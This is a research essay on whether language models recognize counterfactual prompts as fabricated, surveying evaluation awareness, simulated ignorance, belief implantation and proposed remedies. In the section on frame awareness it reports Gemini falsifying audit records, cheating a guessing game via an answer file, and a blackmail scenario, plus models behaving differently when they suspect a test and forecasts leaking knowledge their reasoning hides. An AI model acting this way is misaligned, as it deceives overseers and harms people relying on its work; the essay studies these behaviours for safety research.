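The GPT-3.5 test on newspaper articles and the Llama test in *Believe It or Not* come closer to the question because both tested for authenticity directly. But both models were assistants, and they had to answer an explicit question about the text.

Li and colleagues also found that asking about a text's origin can give a different result from asking about its purpose. On two sets of realistic work tasks, GPT-5.4 almost never gave measuring a model's performance as the motive. But when asked whether the same transcripts came from a test suite or from real use, it nearly always chose the test suite. It had apparently recognized that someone built the tasks, even though they looked useful. A predictor that did the same with prompt A would find the report sensible and still conclude that a user wrote it.

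The judgments also depended on which model had written the replies. Li and colleagues had six models judge real conversations involving each of the six, and every judge found those with Claude Opus 4.5 the most like real use. Although all the conversations were real, the identity of the model in them accounted for 11.25% of the variation in scores, mainly because of the style of its replies and not what users had asked it. Replacing up to nine of the last messages with another model's text did not remove the effect. These results show that the judges were sensitive to style, but not that they could name the author.

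Labels giving each training document's date and web address would allow a more direct measure of what source a base model attributes to a text. If developers insert the labels at random points in the training documents, a user can give the model a page, add the marker that opens a label, and read off the date and address that the model rates most likely. Hubinger and colleagues credit this method to Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds. It works without instruction tuning or any mention of tests. For prompt A, a label with the date 2026 and the address of an amateur fiction forum would suggest that the model takes the prompt for fiction posted there that year.

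In *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models*, Stropkay, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained copies of GPT-2, a small, older language model from OpenAI, from scratch, each on the books of one of eight authors. Each copy predicted unseen text by the author it was trained on more accurately than text by the others. The method also supported R. P. Thompson as the author of the fifteenth Oz book, which was originally published under L. Frank Baum's name.

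Accuracy of this kind gives a predictor evidence about the source, and small differences add up. Suppose that one author's style makes each token of a text 1% more probable, on average, than another's does. Over 2,000 tokens, the odds in favor of the first author reach 1.01²⁰⁰⁰, or about 440 million to one. No real network tracks these odds exactly, but even a rough estimate would be a problem for the user of prompt A. The supporting news article, the rival group's reply and the correction to the appendix are supposed to come from three different writers. If the user wrote all three, or had the same chatbot write them, they may share a style that real documents from three sources would not. Even if each piece is convincing on its own, the shared style could reveal that they came from one source. However, Stropkay and colleagues trained a separate model for every author, so their result shows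 that the clues are in the text but not how much a single general predictor uses them.

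## What models do with a stated world they do not believe

Google gave Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, access to its Gemini 3 model a day before release. Karpathy told the model the date, November 17, 2025. According to a TechCrunch article reprinted by BusinessGhana, the model, whose pretraining data ended in 2024, accused him of trying to trick it. When he showed it news articles, images and search results, it called them AI-generated fakes and listed the "dead giveaways" in the images. Karpathy then realized that he had left the model's search tool off. Once he turned it on, the model found the same headlines and conceded that its internal clock had been wrong.

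Gemini 3 thought the real present was made up, whereas the user of prompt A wants a model to accept a made-up future as real. Gemini 3 reasoned much like the people who doubted Mrs Stewart. Karpathy had chosen all the evidence he showed it, so trickery could explain the tenth article about as well as the first. The search tool gave the model evidence he had not chosen, much as Jaynes's free software did for people who doubted him.

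The headlines were ordinary, and one reported a delay to a video game. Gemini 3 rejected them because of their date. This was poor reasoning, because people only use an assistant after its training data ends, often a year or more after, so it should expect news it has never seen. Gemini 3 seems to have treated the end of its data as the present. A model that rejects true reports from the following year is unlikely to accept a report from 2031.

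### Useful answers from a model that doubts the facts

Three months later, Gemini still had this problem, but it usually gave good answers anyway. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* (Kaufman, 2026) quotes from the reasoning that Gemini 3.0 Pro writes before it replies. When Jeff Kaufman asked who leads the US Department of War, the model correctly named Pete Hegseth, but its reasoning had treated the search results' 2026 dates and mention of a second Trump term as signs of "alternate reality or satire". When he asked which language models were the most advanced, it treated GPT-5.2 and Grok 4 as fictional. When he asked about the vice president hosting a talk show from the White House, it decided that the search results were "almost certainly simulated" and that someone was testing it, then planned to answer as if the results described current reality.

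Overall, Kaufman finds that the model "does nearly always get to a reasonable answer", though it wastes a lot of time and tokens on hypothetical scenarios. He is one user, and he picked examples that struck him as odd. But they show that a model can disbelieve the world a prompt describes and still continue the prompt usefully, just as a child can work out when the train in an exam question arrives while knowing the examiner made it up. Hubinger and colleagues hope for something similar from a predictor that knows it is reading a prompt.

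In these three cases, though, the facts were in the search results, and the model only had to pass them on. Prompt A asks for research that the prompt does not contain. Another of Kaufman's questions is more like prompt A. He asked for the most surprising events of 2026 so far, and the model guessed that he wanted a forecast written as if it were current news. A model that interpreted prompt A the same way would write its own forecast of 2031 as a research report. The user would get what the model can work out today, which might be useful but is not what the prompt was for.

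A model may also have reason to doubt a passage and ignore it. *One Fabrication Is Enough* (2026) describes a test in which models forecast events from five passages of text, one of them a made-up news article. The models based their forecasts on the invented event. When they saw one passage at a time and were asked whether it was fabricated, they could not tell the made-up articles from genuine news, and discarding everything they flagged would have removed at least a third of the genuine news. But when they were told that exactly one of the five was fabricated, they picked the right one 94% of the time. They had some evidence about the article's origin but didn't use it, apparently because their task was to weigh the passages, not check them. This is mildly good news for the user of prompt A.

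In their experiment with false facts in the prompt, Sutradhar and Roger also looked for disbelief inside the model. They used a Jacobian lens, which translates a model's intermediate activations into the words they point toward, and counted words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken". In the original model, these words appeared far more often when the prompt contained a false fact than when it contained no fact. The original model was processing text from another version of the model in the main comparison, but the pattern was similar when it only read the prompt. Counting words is a crude way to measure belief, though the result fits the model's habit of naming the prompt as its source.

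### What the model thinks the scene is for

A model that doubts a scene still has to decide what kind of scene it is. *Models May Behave Worse When Eval Aware* (2026), by researchers at Google DeepMind, examines this and calls a model frame-aware when it recognizes that a situation is not exactly what it appears to be, whether it suspects a test, a puzzle, a piece of fiction or a simulation.

They ran Gemini through three public sets of test scenarios. The largest, ODCV-Bench, has 40 tasks in which a target conflicts with ethics. In one, a clinic needs complete patient records to pass an audit, but some of the data is missing, so the model must either make up entries or let the clinic fail. The second set, Secret Number, gives the model 15 attempts to find a number between 1 and 1,024. After each wrong guess, a program reports whether the target is higher or lower, but 30% of the reports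 are false. Each report therefore gives only about 0.12 bits of information, while identifying one number among 1,024 takes ten bits, so an honest player will usually fail. The answer is in a file the model can open. In the third set, Agentic Misalignment, the model plays an AI at a fictional company and learns from emails that an executive is about to wipe it and is having an affair. The model can stop him only by using the affair to blackmail him.

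One language model judged whether Gemini acted ethically, and another judge prompt rated its frame awareness from 0 to 5 using its full reasoning. The judge looked for signs that Gemini thought someone had designed the scene, such as mentions of an intended solution or of consequences that weren't real. A phrase like "the prompt says" didn't count, because any assistant refers to its instructions. A score of 2 or more meant clear awareness, and the researchers adjusted the prompt until such scores agreed with their own reading of the runs. A judge model from another company gave similar results.

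Gemini behaved unethically almost as often in the clearly frame-aware runs as it did overall. The difference lay in what it took the scene to be:

| Gemini's reading of the scene | Unethical actions, compared with its overall rate |
|---|---|
| A trap, such as bait or an attempt to make it break its rules | Fewer; Gemini avoided them |
| A test of its safety or ethics | Fewer |
| A puzzle or a test of ability | More |
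| A simulation or role-play without real consequences | More |

Most of the aware runs fell under the safety-test or puzzle reading, so the other two rows rest on fewer examples. Some runs mixed the readings. In one, Gemini called the task a classic test of AI ethics, raised the possibility of a trap, and then falsified the data while praising the puzzle as clever.

The evidence is correlational, and the researchers say they have no direct evidence that the readings caused the behavior. The scenes themselves could have caused both. A guessing game with the answer in a nearby file looks like a puzzle and also makes cheating easy, while a clinic's records look more like a test of ethics. Gemini might also have called a scene a puzzle to justify what it would have done anyway. The researchers doubt this, because this kind of test scores a model's actions, not its reasons. They suspect that Gemini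 is unusually inclined to interpret contrived scenes as puzzles or games.

If the readings do matter, we could not predict what a model will write just from knowing that it does not believe prompt A. A model that took the prompt for a test of honesty might add a note that it cannot know what happened in 2031. One that took it for a test of ability might try hard to devise an impressive method, and one that took it for role-play would go along with the fiction. Role-play could lead to invented results in a research report, even though it sounds like what the user wants. In one of the quoted runs, Gemini reasoned that it could invent plausible dates because it was in a simulation, and the same reasoning would permit inventing results. Prompt B could have a similar problem, since a model that reads it as a game of alternate history has no reason to make its theory of machine control sound.

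### Telling a model to forget

Prompt B also needs the stated past to shape the model's output. Several groups have tested a simpler case by telling an assistant to answer as if its knowledge ended at some earlier date. Most of them wanted to know whether people can test forecasting models on old events, but their results also show how much present-day knowledge still affects the answers.

*Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses three kinds of question. Some ask directly for a fact that later changed, such as who the US president is. Others ask what a word means, so a model with a 2010 cutoff should describe "TikTok" as the sound of a clock, not a video app. The hardest depend on a later event that the question doesn't mention. For example, a model with a 2018 cutoff should say that the Tokyo Olympics will take place in 2020, because the pandemic that delayed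 them by a year came after its cutoff. An attempt counted as a success if the instruction changed the model's answer or, for word meanings, moved it closer to the old definition. The table gives average success rates over two wordings of the instruction.

| Question | DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1 | OpenAI o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts asked for directly | 82.5% | 84% | 89% |
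| Word meanings | 70.0% | 67% | 59% |
| Effects of an unmentioned later event | 19.2% | 71% | 51% |

The first three models could hide a later fact when the question pointed to it, but their answers still reflected its consequences. This resembles Jermyn's worry about airplanes in a world that never had an industrial revolution. A ban on computing research from 1985 would have changed banking, air travel, medicine and most office work by 2015. A model that only leaves out computers might still describe an author who books a flight in two minutes. DeepSeek-R1 and o3, which reason at length before answering, did much better, so the fault may largely disappear in more capable models.

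Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, had the model write two sentences before answering, one restating its cutoff and one recalling relevant facts from before that date, with their years. On the questions about unmentioned events, this raised the share of correct answers from 39% to 59% for Llama 3.3 70B and from 51% to 66% for GPT-4o. Telling GPT-4o only to think step by step lowered its share to 25%, perhaps because it recalled the later events as it reasoned.

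They also built a set of 900 wars, battles and other events since the thirteenth century. They asked the model whether each event had ever occurred, giving a cutoff zero to nine years before the event, so the right answer was always no. Llama 3.3 70B answered correctly 72.0% of the time with the plain instruction and 89.5% with the two added sentences. The set included only events the model could date correctly, so every wrong answer was a failure to hold back something it knew.

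The two studies disagree about how bad the problem is. Given the same instruction, GPT-4o changed its answer on 14% of the questions about unmentioned events in Gao and colleagues' test and on 57% in Asai and colleagues'. The later test kept only questions that all its models had answered correctly without a cutoff, which may explain some of the gap. The rates depend heavily on the choice of questions, and neither is a good estimate of how often a model would slip in a long document.

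The wording of the instruction matters too. *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know* (Ding, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared "Assume today is May 1, 2009" with "Use only information available before May 1, 2009". Both set the same limit, but models used more knowledge from after that date with the first wording. They also did worse when the limit came after the question instead of before it. Newer commercial models were not consistently better. Prompts A and B are closer to the first wording, since they imply a date without forbidding anything. The second wording would be hard to add to prompt B, because real journal articles don't tell their authors which facts to use.

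### Leaks that leave no trace in the text

A model can also obey such an instruction in everything it writes and still use what it knows. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Simulated Ignorance Fails* with about 470 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. About 200 had resolved before all nine models' training cutoffs, so the models had probably seen the answers. The rest had resolved after every cutoff. Each model gave a probability *p* for each question, and its error was the Brier score, (*p* − *y*)², where *y* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25, and a perfect one scores zero.

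The instruction was to use only knowledge from before January 1, 2023, which was earlier than any of the answers. If it worked, the models should do equally well on both groups of questions, so the measure of failure is the gap between them:

Gap = average score on questions resolved after every cutoff − average score on questions resolved before any cutoff

The instruction closed 48% of the original gap. It closed the most on business questions (91%) and the least on geopolitical ones (33%). Events like elections get far more coverage, which may make them harder for models to set aside.

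Human forecasters on the same site did about equally well on both groups, scoring 0.232 and 0.243, which suggests that the older questions were not simply easier. Each model's scores also worsened sharply at its own cutoff. On questions from the last quarter of 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data ran to about the end of that year, scored 0.136, while GPT-5.1, whose training data ended in September, scored 0.204. GPT-5.1 did slightly better on questions that neither model could have known about.

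When the models also wrote out their reasoning, an automatic check found that over 98% of it contained no reference to anything after the cutoff, but the gap remained. The models trained to reason at length had the cleanest reasoning but leaked the most, with a gap of 0.097 compared with 0.067 for the others. In one example, Gemini 2.5 Pro reasoned that a lasting ceasefire in a war like the one in Ukraine might have a 10–20% chance within a year, then gave a forecast of 4%. No such ceasefire happened. One example doesn't prove a leak, but a leak would produce forecasts like this one, which was more accurate than the reasoning behind it.

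This seems to conflict with Gao and colleagues' finding that reasoning models handled unmentioned events much better, but the two tests measure different things. A model that reasons for longer can work out that the pandemic lies beyond its cutoff and choose 2020 as the year of the Olympics. It is much harder to detect that knowing an outcome has made one probability seem more natural than another.

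An article written for prompt B could therefore contain no anachronisms and still come from an author who knows what has happened since 1985. For example, the model might give the most space to problems that later proved important. That isn't bad in itself, because the user wants good research and doesn't care about historical accuracy for its own sake. But the ban would then have changed only the article's vocabulary, when it was supposed to change who is writing.

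Prompt A is set in 2031, after the training data ends, so the model lacks knowledge that an author in 2031 would have, rather than having later knowledge to hide. On the questions that resolved after every model's cutoff, the models averaged about 0.24, hardly better than always answering 50%. The human forecasters did no better, so this mostly shows how hard the questions were to predict, but an author in 2031 would already know the answers.

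### Writing from another year

The user of prompt A or prompt B needs a long piece of writing, which is a harder test than a single fact or forecast. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens, 2025) tests how well models write as if from the past. GPT-4o received passages from books published between 1905 and 1914, along with the date, and was asked to continue in the same style. A separate model trained to date prose placed most of the continuations in the twenty-first century. Showing GPT-4o twenty examples instead of one did not help. In another test, GPT-4o and its smaller version answered questions as if in 1914, and up to 20% of the answers contained disclaimers such as "in 1914, it is not yet known". A model that writes this is responding to the user's request instead of writing as an author in 1914 would.

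Newer models match a given date far more closely, but their prose can still be recognized as a model's. In *Chronologic* (2026), Underwood, Qiu and colleagues tested models on English writing from 1831 to 1930. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.3 out of 100 for matching the style of the requested date, but only 23.7 on a second style measure, which reflects how well a passage passes for authentic historical text. On tasks that asked for a new passage from a particular kind of author, it scored 71.4, on a scale where genuine passages average 90. Its answers tended to exaggerate whatever seems old-fashioned now, with too many thees and thous and overly pious women. Reasoning models chose a genuine passage over one of their own poor answers 71–84% of the time. This supports Hubinger and colleagues' expectation that recognizing a realistic text is easier than writing one.

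A caricature of 1880 is easy to spot because we can compare it with real documents from the time. Nobody has a genuine report from 2031 or an article from a world without computers, so a reader could not check the outputs for prompts A and B in the same way. If models exaggerate there too, their report from 2031 might dwell on whatever people in 2026 expect of the future.

Almost all of these results come from assistants, and a base model might behave differently. It has not been trained to follow instructions, so telling it to forget would have little effect, and it would accuse the user of a trick only if the document's author would. Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) make one of the few direct comparisons in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* They gave models phrases like "In 1960 there", varying the year, and checked whether the next word was more likely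 to be in the past tense, such as "was", or in the present or future, such as "will". The model's implied present is the year at which the past tense stops being more likely. In 13 base models, the implied present was on average within about ten months of the end of the training data.

When asked outright for the current year, base versions of the open model OLMo 2 gave scattered answers that depended on the wording. The model settled on one year, 2023, only after the first stage of tuning. Tuning may therefore be part of the reason Gemini 3 insisted that the year was 2024. A base model may have no firm answer when asked the year, yet use tense in a way that implies a fairly exact present date.

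That present is hard to change. When a system prompt gave a different current year, a small OLMo 2 model trained on such prompts stated the new year correctly for 94.6% of the 351 years from 1900 to 2250. Its verb tenses matched the new year only 1.7% of the time, and the present they implied always fell between 2019 and 2030. Among the other models that van Adrichem and colleagues tested, Qwen3.5-27B had the highest tense match, at 53.3%, and the rest stayed below 40%.

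These figures come from tuned models and sentences a few words long. A base model given several pages of prompt A would have many more cues, including any sentences that describe 2029 in the past tense, and it might follow them. But if it still treated the present as being near 2026, its report could slip into describing the late 2020s as the future.

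## Proposed remedies and their limits

A user who still wants the rest of the 2031 report has two broad options. One is to make prompt A so convincing that the predictor takes it for a real document. The other is to accept that the predictor will recognize a prompt and to change what the predictor does next. Hubinger and colleagues discuss both in a 2023 paper, the source of most of the remedies below. They tested almost none of these remedies, but later experiments with other aims are relevant to several.

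### More evidence

The obvious remedy is to give the predictor more evidence that the document is real. To keep it from taking an alignment textbook for an April Fools' joke, Hubinger and colleagues suggest showing it the same post on several days other than April 1, along with technical analyses by other people, news articles from reliable sources, and testimonials cryptographically signed by alignment researchers. Only the holder of a secret key can produce such a signature, but anyone can check it.

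The method assumes that the added documents would probably not exist unless the textbook were real. That is a fair assumption when the alternative is that the textbook comes from a joke or a novel, but a user can type a news article as easily as a textbook, so the documents are much stronger evidence against fiction than against the prompt hypothesis. Digital signatures don't solve this problem, because a user who can't forge them has none to put in the prompt. Real researchers could agree to sign a false statement, but their signatures would not be evidence of its truth to a predictor that knew of the arrangement. The user could also make up the digits of a signature. A base model probably couldn't check them, since that takes a long calculation, but a signature it can't check is no more convincing than a sentence claiming that the researchers agree.

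### A second model as judge

Hubinger and colleagues also propose training a second model, a discriminator, to judge whether an input is real, and giving the predictor only the inputs that pass. They point out that the discriminator has to be as good at spotting prompts as the predictor is. Suppose a user writes 1,000 versions of prompt A. The discriminator rejects 980 and passes 20, but 18 of those 20 have flaws that only the predictor can detect, and the other two have none. Writing more versions doesn't help if the proportions stay the same.

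A copy of the predictor would be an equally capable judge. But prompt A's main flaw is its content, since a major advance by 2031 may be improbable however well the user describes it. The copy would probably reject every version until the user toned down the advance.

Safety researchers use models to judge realism. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) tests AI agents by continuing real work sessions. A judge model compares each test with a genuine session and decides which is more realistic. The tests' "realism win rate" is the share of comparisons in which the judge picks the test, and a rate of 50% would mean that the judge can't tell the two apart. The paper compares 90 tests with 30 genuine sessions, ten of which contain misbehavior, so that the judge can't recognize a test by misbehavior alone. Some genuine sessions look more realistic than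 others, so the paper mainly checks whether the rate changes between a session and its continuation. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) takes its genuine examples from the UK AI Security Institute's own use of the coding assistant Claude Code.

Both methods need genuine examples, and nobody has any from 2031 or from a world that banned computing research. A judge trained on today's reports would treat the date 2031 as a flaw. If the user told it to ignore the date, it would judge only how well the text imitates a report from 2026.

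Hubinger and colleagues suggest another use of the discriminator, to address inconsistencies in prompts. The user conditions the predictor on the discriminator's output, such as "dog", instead of supplying text or an image, and the predictor generates a matching picture. For prompt A, the condition would be that the discriminator classifies the text as a genuine report from 2031. The user then can't introduce inconsistencies, but the discriminator's output is another observation, and a skillful forgery would produce the same output.

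### Leaving things out

A user can also leave out details that are too hard to fake. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a full camera frame from the future, which nobody can produce now. The predictor then has to average over what the missing details might be, as it does with everything else it can't observe.

However, Hubinger and colleagues note in a footnote that the gaps are themselves evidence of a fake. If a document lacks only things that are hard to fake, the most likely reason is that somebody faked the rest.

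Suppose the user extends prompt A with a full introduction. A genuine introduction from 2031 would cite work from 2027 to 2030, and the user doesn't know of any. If one in 500 genuine introductions cites nothing from those years, but half of made-up ones do the same, the omission multiplies the odds that the text is a prompt by 250. The user could invent the citations, and a predictor whose data ends in 2026 couldn't check them. Invented citations wouldn't work for prompt B, because the predictor's data includes a great deal about what people published before 2015.

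Gaps in a prompt are safest when a genuine document would have them too. Prompt A stops at its first heading, where a reader would not yet expect citations. A short prompt therefore has fewer suspicious gaps, but it leaves more room for the text to be fiction, and the usual way to rule that out is to add documents. The user can't fully follow both the advice to keep the prompt short and the advice to add documents.

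### Asking for less

A user could instead describe a less surprising world, such as one in which an institute reports a modest improvement in 2027. In the earlier example, each astonishing claim divided the odds that the text was a genuine document by fifty, and the text could include only three such claims without a prompt becoming the more likely explanation. Milder claims reduce the odds less.

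Hubinger and colleagues suggest a way to choose how unlikely a condition to include in a prompt. The user lists conditions from most to least likely, measures how the output improves down the list, and stops when it no longer does. Beyond that point, the output is already as good as the model can produce, so less likely conditions only add risk. Hubinger and colleagues propose this to keep the model from predicting text written by dangerous AIs, but it would also make the model less likely to attribute the text to a user. The procedure requires measuring output quality, which is difficult for new research.

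The user also needs to know which conditions the model gives a low probability. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a model accurate enough about international politics to give a major nuclear war an extremely low probability, while its users think one quite possible. Users could query the model for its probabilities of future events, but Hubinger and colleagues expect it to be much harder to get probabilities for alternative versions of the present.

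A mild condition limits what the user gains. If a text announces something that researchers would probably have achieved next year anyway, the user gains about a year. Asking for a great advance by a nearer date makes the text less plausible, since a full solution to the alignment problem is less likely to appear within one year than within twenty.

Hubinger and colleagues consider making up for this by splitting a problem into many parts and asking for each in a separate run. But they warn against feeding the results of one run into the next, because a year's worth of research is much less likely to appear overnight than over a year, so each step makes the prompt less plausible. Suppose each of a project's ten steps has one chance in 100 of appearing soon. Ten separate prompts can each describe a one-in-100 event. A prompt that presents nine finished steps and asks for the tenth describes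 an event with a probability of 10⁻¹⁸, if the steps are independent. The method therefore suits work that many people could do side by side, which excludes much of the research that users want from another world.

### True dates and addresses

The other remedies change the training so that recognizing a prompt does less harm. One is to label every training document with its true date and web address. A user could then ask for a report labeled with a date in 2031 and the institute's address. Hubinger and colleagues want developers to commit to using only genuine labels in training, and to make this as obvious to the model as possible. Users may still type false labels afterwards, because ideally the model learns only how its training data was produced, not how users' inputs are.

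Labels must be very accurate to help. In the invented numbers for prompt A, fiction and hoaxes started out 10,000 times as probable as a genuine report. Suppose every genuine report carries the label the user types, and fiction and hoaxes carry it only by mistake. If one in 1,000 of them carries it, fiction and hoaxes are still ten times as probable as a genuine report. If one in a million does, a genuine report is 100 times as probable as fiction and hoaxes. The label therefore makes a genuine report more probable than fiction and hoaxes only if such mistakes are rarer than one in 10,000.

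The calculation leaves out users, who can type any label they like. Labels therefore work only on a predictor with a narrow camera. A predictor with a broad camera would learn that true labels come from training and false ones from users. Labels also don't help with prompt B, because a correct date of 2015 doesn't make the ban on computing research more probable.

Developers have tried such labels for other reasons. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) puts the web address in front of each training document, then leaves it out for the last 10% of training so that the model also works without one. Adding a suitable real or made-up address to a prompt then steers the model's output. This is encouraging, but the paper also tested scrambled addresses and concluded that the addresses mainly help by grouping documents from the same source. No training document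 has a label dated 2031, so the model would have to understand what the date means and extend the pattern, which is more than grouping requires.

*When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found, in experiments with artificial grammars, that labels improved performance on tasks with long prompts but not on those with short ones, because the models became worse at inferring hidden context from a small amount of text. This could help the user of prompt A, because a model that relies on the label may be less likely to detect that the content is implausible. But the model may also be worse at inferring who the report's author is and what that person knows, which the user needs it to do well.

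Hubinger and colleagues also suggest training on documents in order of date, so that the model always predicts text later than anything it has trained on. Predicting text from after the cutoff would then be the same kind of task as those in training. But if the developers sort the data finely, the model is trained to predict only a short way ahead, and if they sort it into a few large blocks, it gets very few examples of predicting ahead. Either way, it would learn little about predicting text from five years later.

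### Taking prompts out of the training data

Hubinger and colleagues suggest either removing prompts from the training data or adding a condition that rules out a published collection of prompts, so that the predictor doesn't take prompt A for an entry in one. In the earlier invented example, removing 99 of every 100 prompts was far from enough.

Developers can remove prompts from the training data only if they can find them. Some come in lists, but others are in software, research papers, transcribed screenshots, and forum posts. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting. Instead of writing the poem, the model continued with the closing brackets and settings of a Jupyter notebook, a file format for code, as if the request were a string in a program. A filter that removed every file like that would also remove a lot of useful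 code.

Hubinger and colleagues discuss a similar plan for keeping AI-written text out of the training data. They hope that a model trained on text about AI systems, but never on their output, will learn that its camera doesn't record such output. But they point out that this rule no longer fits the data if any AI-written text gets through. A few missed prompts would likewise be evidence that the predictor's camera does record prompts. Labels may work better, because a predictor trained on prompt collections under their own addresses has less reason to expect a prompt under the address of a research institute.

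Developers could also train only on text written before people began prompting models, which would remove the source of the problem but exclude all later data.

### Building the condition into the training data

Developers could go further and remove everything from the training data that makes the condition seem implausible, so that the model learns about a world where the condition holds. Hubinger and colleagues mention this briefly and add that the model must not simply learn to predict the filter.

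For prompt B, the filter would have to remove every text since 1985 that conflicts with the ban, including software manuals, novels in which someone checks email, most company reports, and a large part of medicine and physics. The gardening books, sermons and family letters that remain would fit either a world without computers or a world full of computers in which the model's developers had deleted every mention of them. But a real ban would have left traces such as protests, smuggling cases and angry editorials, and the filtered data has none. A good predictor would therefore favor the explanation that the data was filtered, and would continue prompt B with what a modern author would write on the subject without mentioning computers.

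The developers could add the missing traces themselves. *Believe It or Not* tested a small version of this with 24 false claims. For each claim, one model trained on 40,000 artificial documents that assumed the claim was true, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. Another received a system prompt, the best of 20 that a separate model had written to be as convincing as possible. Both methods made the model apply the claim to related tasks, but the prompted models often gave it up when another model argued against it. The models trained on documents mostly held on to it, even when instructed to reason from first principles. Training on documents also worked at least as well on larger models and on models that knew about the method.

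The results depended heavily on the claim. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems, but recognized it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. A classifier reading the model's activations could separate most of the false claims from true ones. It failed only on three of the five claims about recent events before the training cutoff and on all the claims about events after it. That seems to favor prompt A, which also concerns the time after the cutoff. But the researchers had mostly trained the model to believe that surprising real events hadn't happened, which is easier to accept than a scientific breakthrough.

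The artificial documents also contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text does, and the researchers suspect that their classifier used this difference. A capable predictor could also use it to infer that somebody had added the documents. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) adds that a model trained this way may be playing a role rather than believing the claim.

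Developers may not have to rewrite everything, though. Marks and colleagues describe a model that learned to use archaic names for birds and then stated that the United States has 38 states, which was true in the late 1870s and 1880s. A narrow cue had shifted the model's answers on other subjects to the same period. But the model had trained on plenty of nineteenth-century text, and it has seen none from an imagined 2015 without computers.

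### Training the model to go along

The remaining remedy is to train the predictor to continue a prompt as if it were a real document, even when it recognizes the prompt as one. Hubinger and colleagues think a model might learn to do this on its own. If it doesn't, developers could reward that behavior.

Rewards can push a model a long way from its original predictions, so Hubinger and colleagues favor adding a penalty for moving away from them. They cite a result by Korbak and colleagues that such training approximates a Bayesian update. If *p*(*c*) is the original probability of a continuation, *r*(*c*) its reward and *β* the strength of the penalty, the ideal result is:

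*q*(*c*) is proportional to *p*(*c*) × exp(*r*(*c*) / *β*)

Suppose that a model given prompt A originally continues the report 10% of the time and extends the prompt 90% of the time. Continuing the report earns a reward of 1, and extending the prompt earns 0. The probability of continuing the report rises to 23% with *β* = 1 and to 94% with *β* = 0.2. With no penalty (*β* = 0), the model would write whatever earns the most reward, however unlikely that text originally was.

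The reward doesn't determine which rule the model learns. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a model rewarded for being helpful might learn to predict a helpful AI or an AI that pretends to be helpful. Similarly, a model rewarded for convincing reports might learn to predict an honest author from 2031 or a present-day author who is good at imitating one. Judges today could not tell the two apart, since nobody knows what a report from 2031 should contain.

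Sutradhar and Roger come closest to testing this remedy. Their training made models absorb false facts from a labeled field of the prompt. Claude models invented about 10,000 false facts in 31 subject areas and, for each fact, wrote hundreds of documents that treated it as true. Sutradhar and Roger then trained small open models on these documents, with the relevant fact in the field before each one. They included some true facts so that the models would not learn to treat the field as a sign of falsehood.

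The trained models also acted on facts they had not been trained on. On simple questions, Qwen3-8B used a false fact without mentioning its source in 9% of cases before training, 65% after training on 100 facts, and 86% after training on 10,000. Words like "false" and "mistaken" no longer stood out in its activations. It could still tell real things from invented ones, an ability that training on a single false fact tends to damage. The models had apparently learned a general rule for treating stated facts as true, which is roughly what the user of prompt A wants.

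The rule was weakest in the cases where the user needs it most. The models gave up facts more easily when a questioner pushed back, especially facts dated after the training cutoff, like prompt A's advance, and facts that plainly contradict what they had learned, like prompt B's ban. Sutradhar and Roger also rewarded the models for not mentioning the source, which raised the rate further, but they caution that this may only have taught the models to leave the source out of their answers. They tested models with 7 to 27 billion parameters and think larger ones may be harder to persuade.

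Claude wrote the training documents in the present, so a model trained on them learns what Claude would write about an imagined world. It doesn't practice working out what the people of that world would have discovered.

### Whether companies will solve it anyway

Hubinger and colleagues expect companies to solve this problem anyway, because a model that only extends prompts is hard to sell. If they are right, users of counterfactual prompts can wait for the solution.

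Companies stopped their chatbots from extending the user's question by changing the document the model continues. Marks and colleagues explain that early assistants were base models given a transcript of a conversation between a user and a helpful assistant. One version began with fourteen sample conversations. The most probable next text was the assistant's reply, so the predictor answered the user by continuing the transcript. Companies later added training on such dialogues, which made the replies better and more reliable.

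In this arrangement, the text openly includes a user making a request, so the model doesn't have to take the request for anything else, and the prompt doesn't have to make it look as if it came from 2031. Outside this format the old behavior remains, as with the poem about cats. Marks and colleagues saw it even in a chat, when a user's whole message was the word "prompt" in curly brackets, a common placeholder in software, and Claude Opus 4.5 continued with many lines of Python code.

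Commercial incentives therefore led companies to solve a different problem. Customers want answers to their questions, and a company can provide them without teaching a model to predict documents from another world. When a user pastes in the opening of the 2031 report and asks an assistant for the rest, the prompt reads as a request from someone in the present for a report with a future date, so the natural response is to make one up.

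Training experiments suggest that models treat a request as an explanation for the text that follows. Marks and colleagues describe models that learned to insert security flaws into code and then, in unrelated conversations, expressed a wish to harm people. When the user's message in each training example asked for insecure code, the model did not become broadly harmful. The code was essentially the same, but the request explained it, so it was no longer evidence of malice. Similarly, when a user has requested a report, the report is no longer evidence that anyone made an advance.

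An assistant that writes a fictional report may still do good work. Gemini gave sensible answers about news that it thought was invented, and an assistant asked for the method behind an imaginary breakthrough could seriously try to devise one. But the user would then get a present-day AI's own research under a false date, and could have asked for that research directly. Hubinger and colleagues wanted predictions of what human researchers would write to avoid relying on an AI author.

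Sutradhar and Roger want models that accept a false description of the world, so that in safety tests a model doesn't behave well just because it knows it is being tested. In their first trials, the labeled field did not clearly work better than putting the same statement in an ordinary system prompt. Safety tests also only require a model to act as if a stated fact were true, which is easier than predicting what scholars would have written after thirty years without computers.

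### An author playing an assistant

Marks and colleagues call their account of assistants the persona selection model. During pretraining, a language model learns to write many characters, or personas, drawn from real people, fiction and descriptions of AI systems. Later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. The model is like an author, and a user chatting with it is mostly talking to a character.

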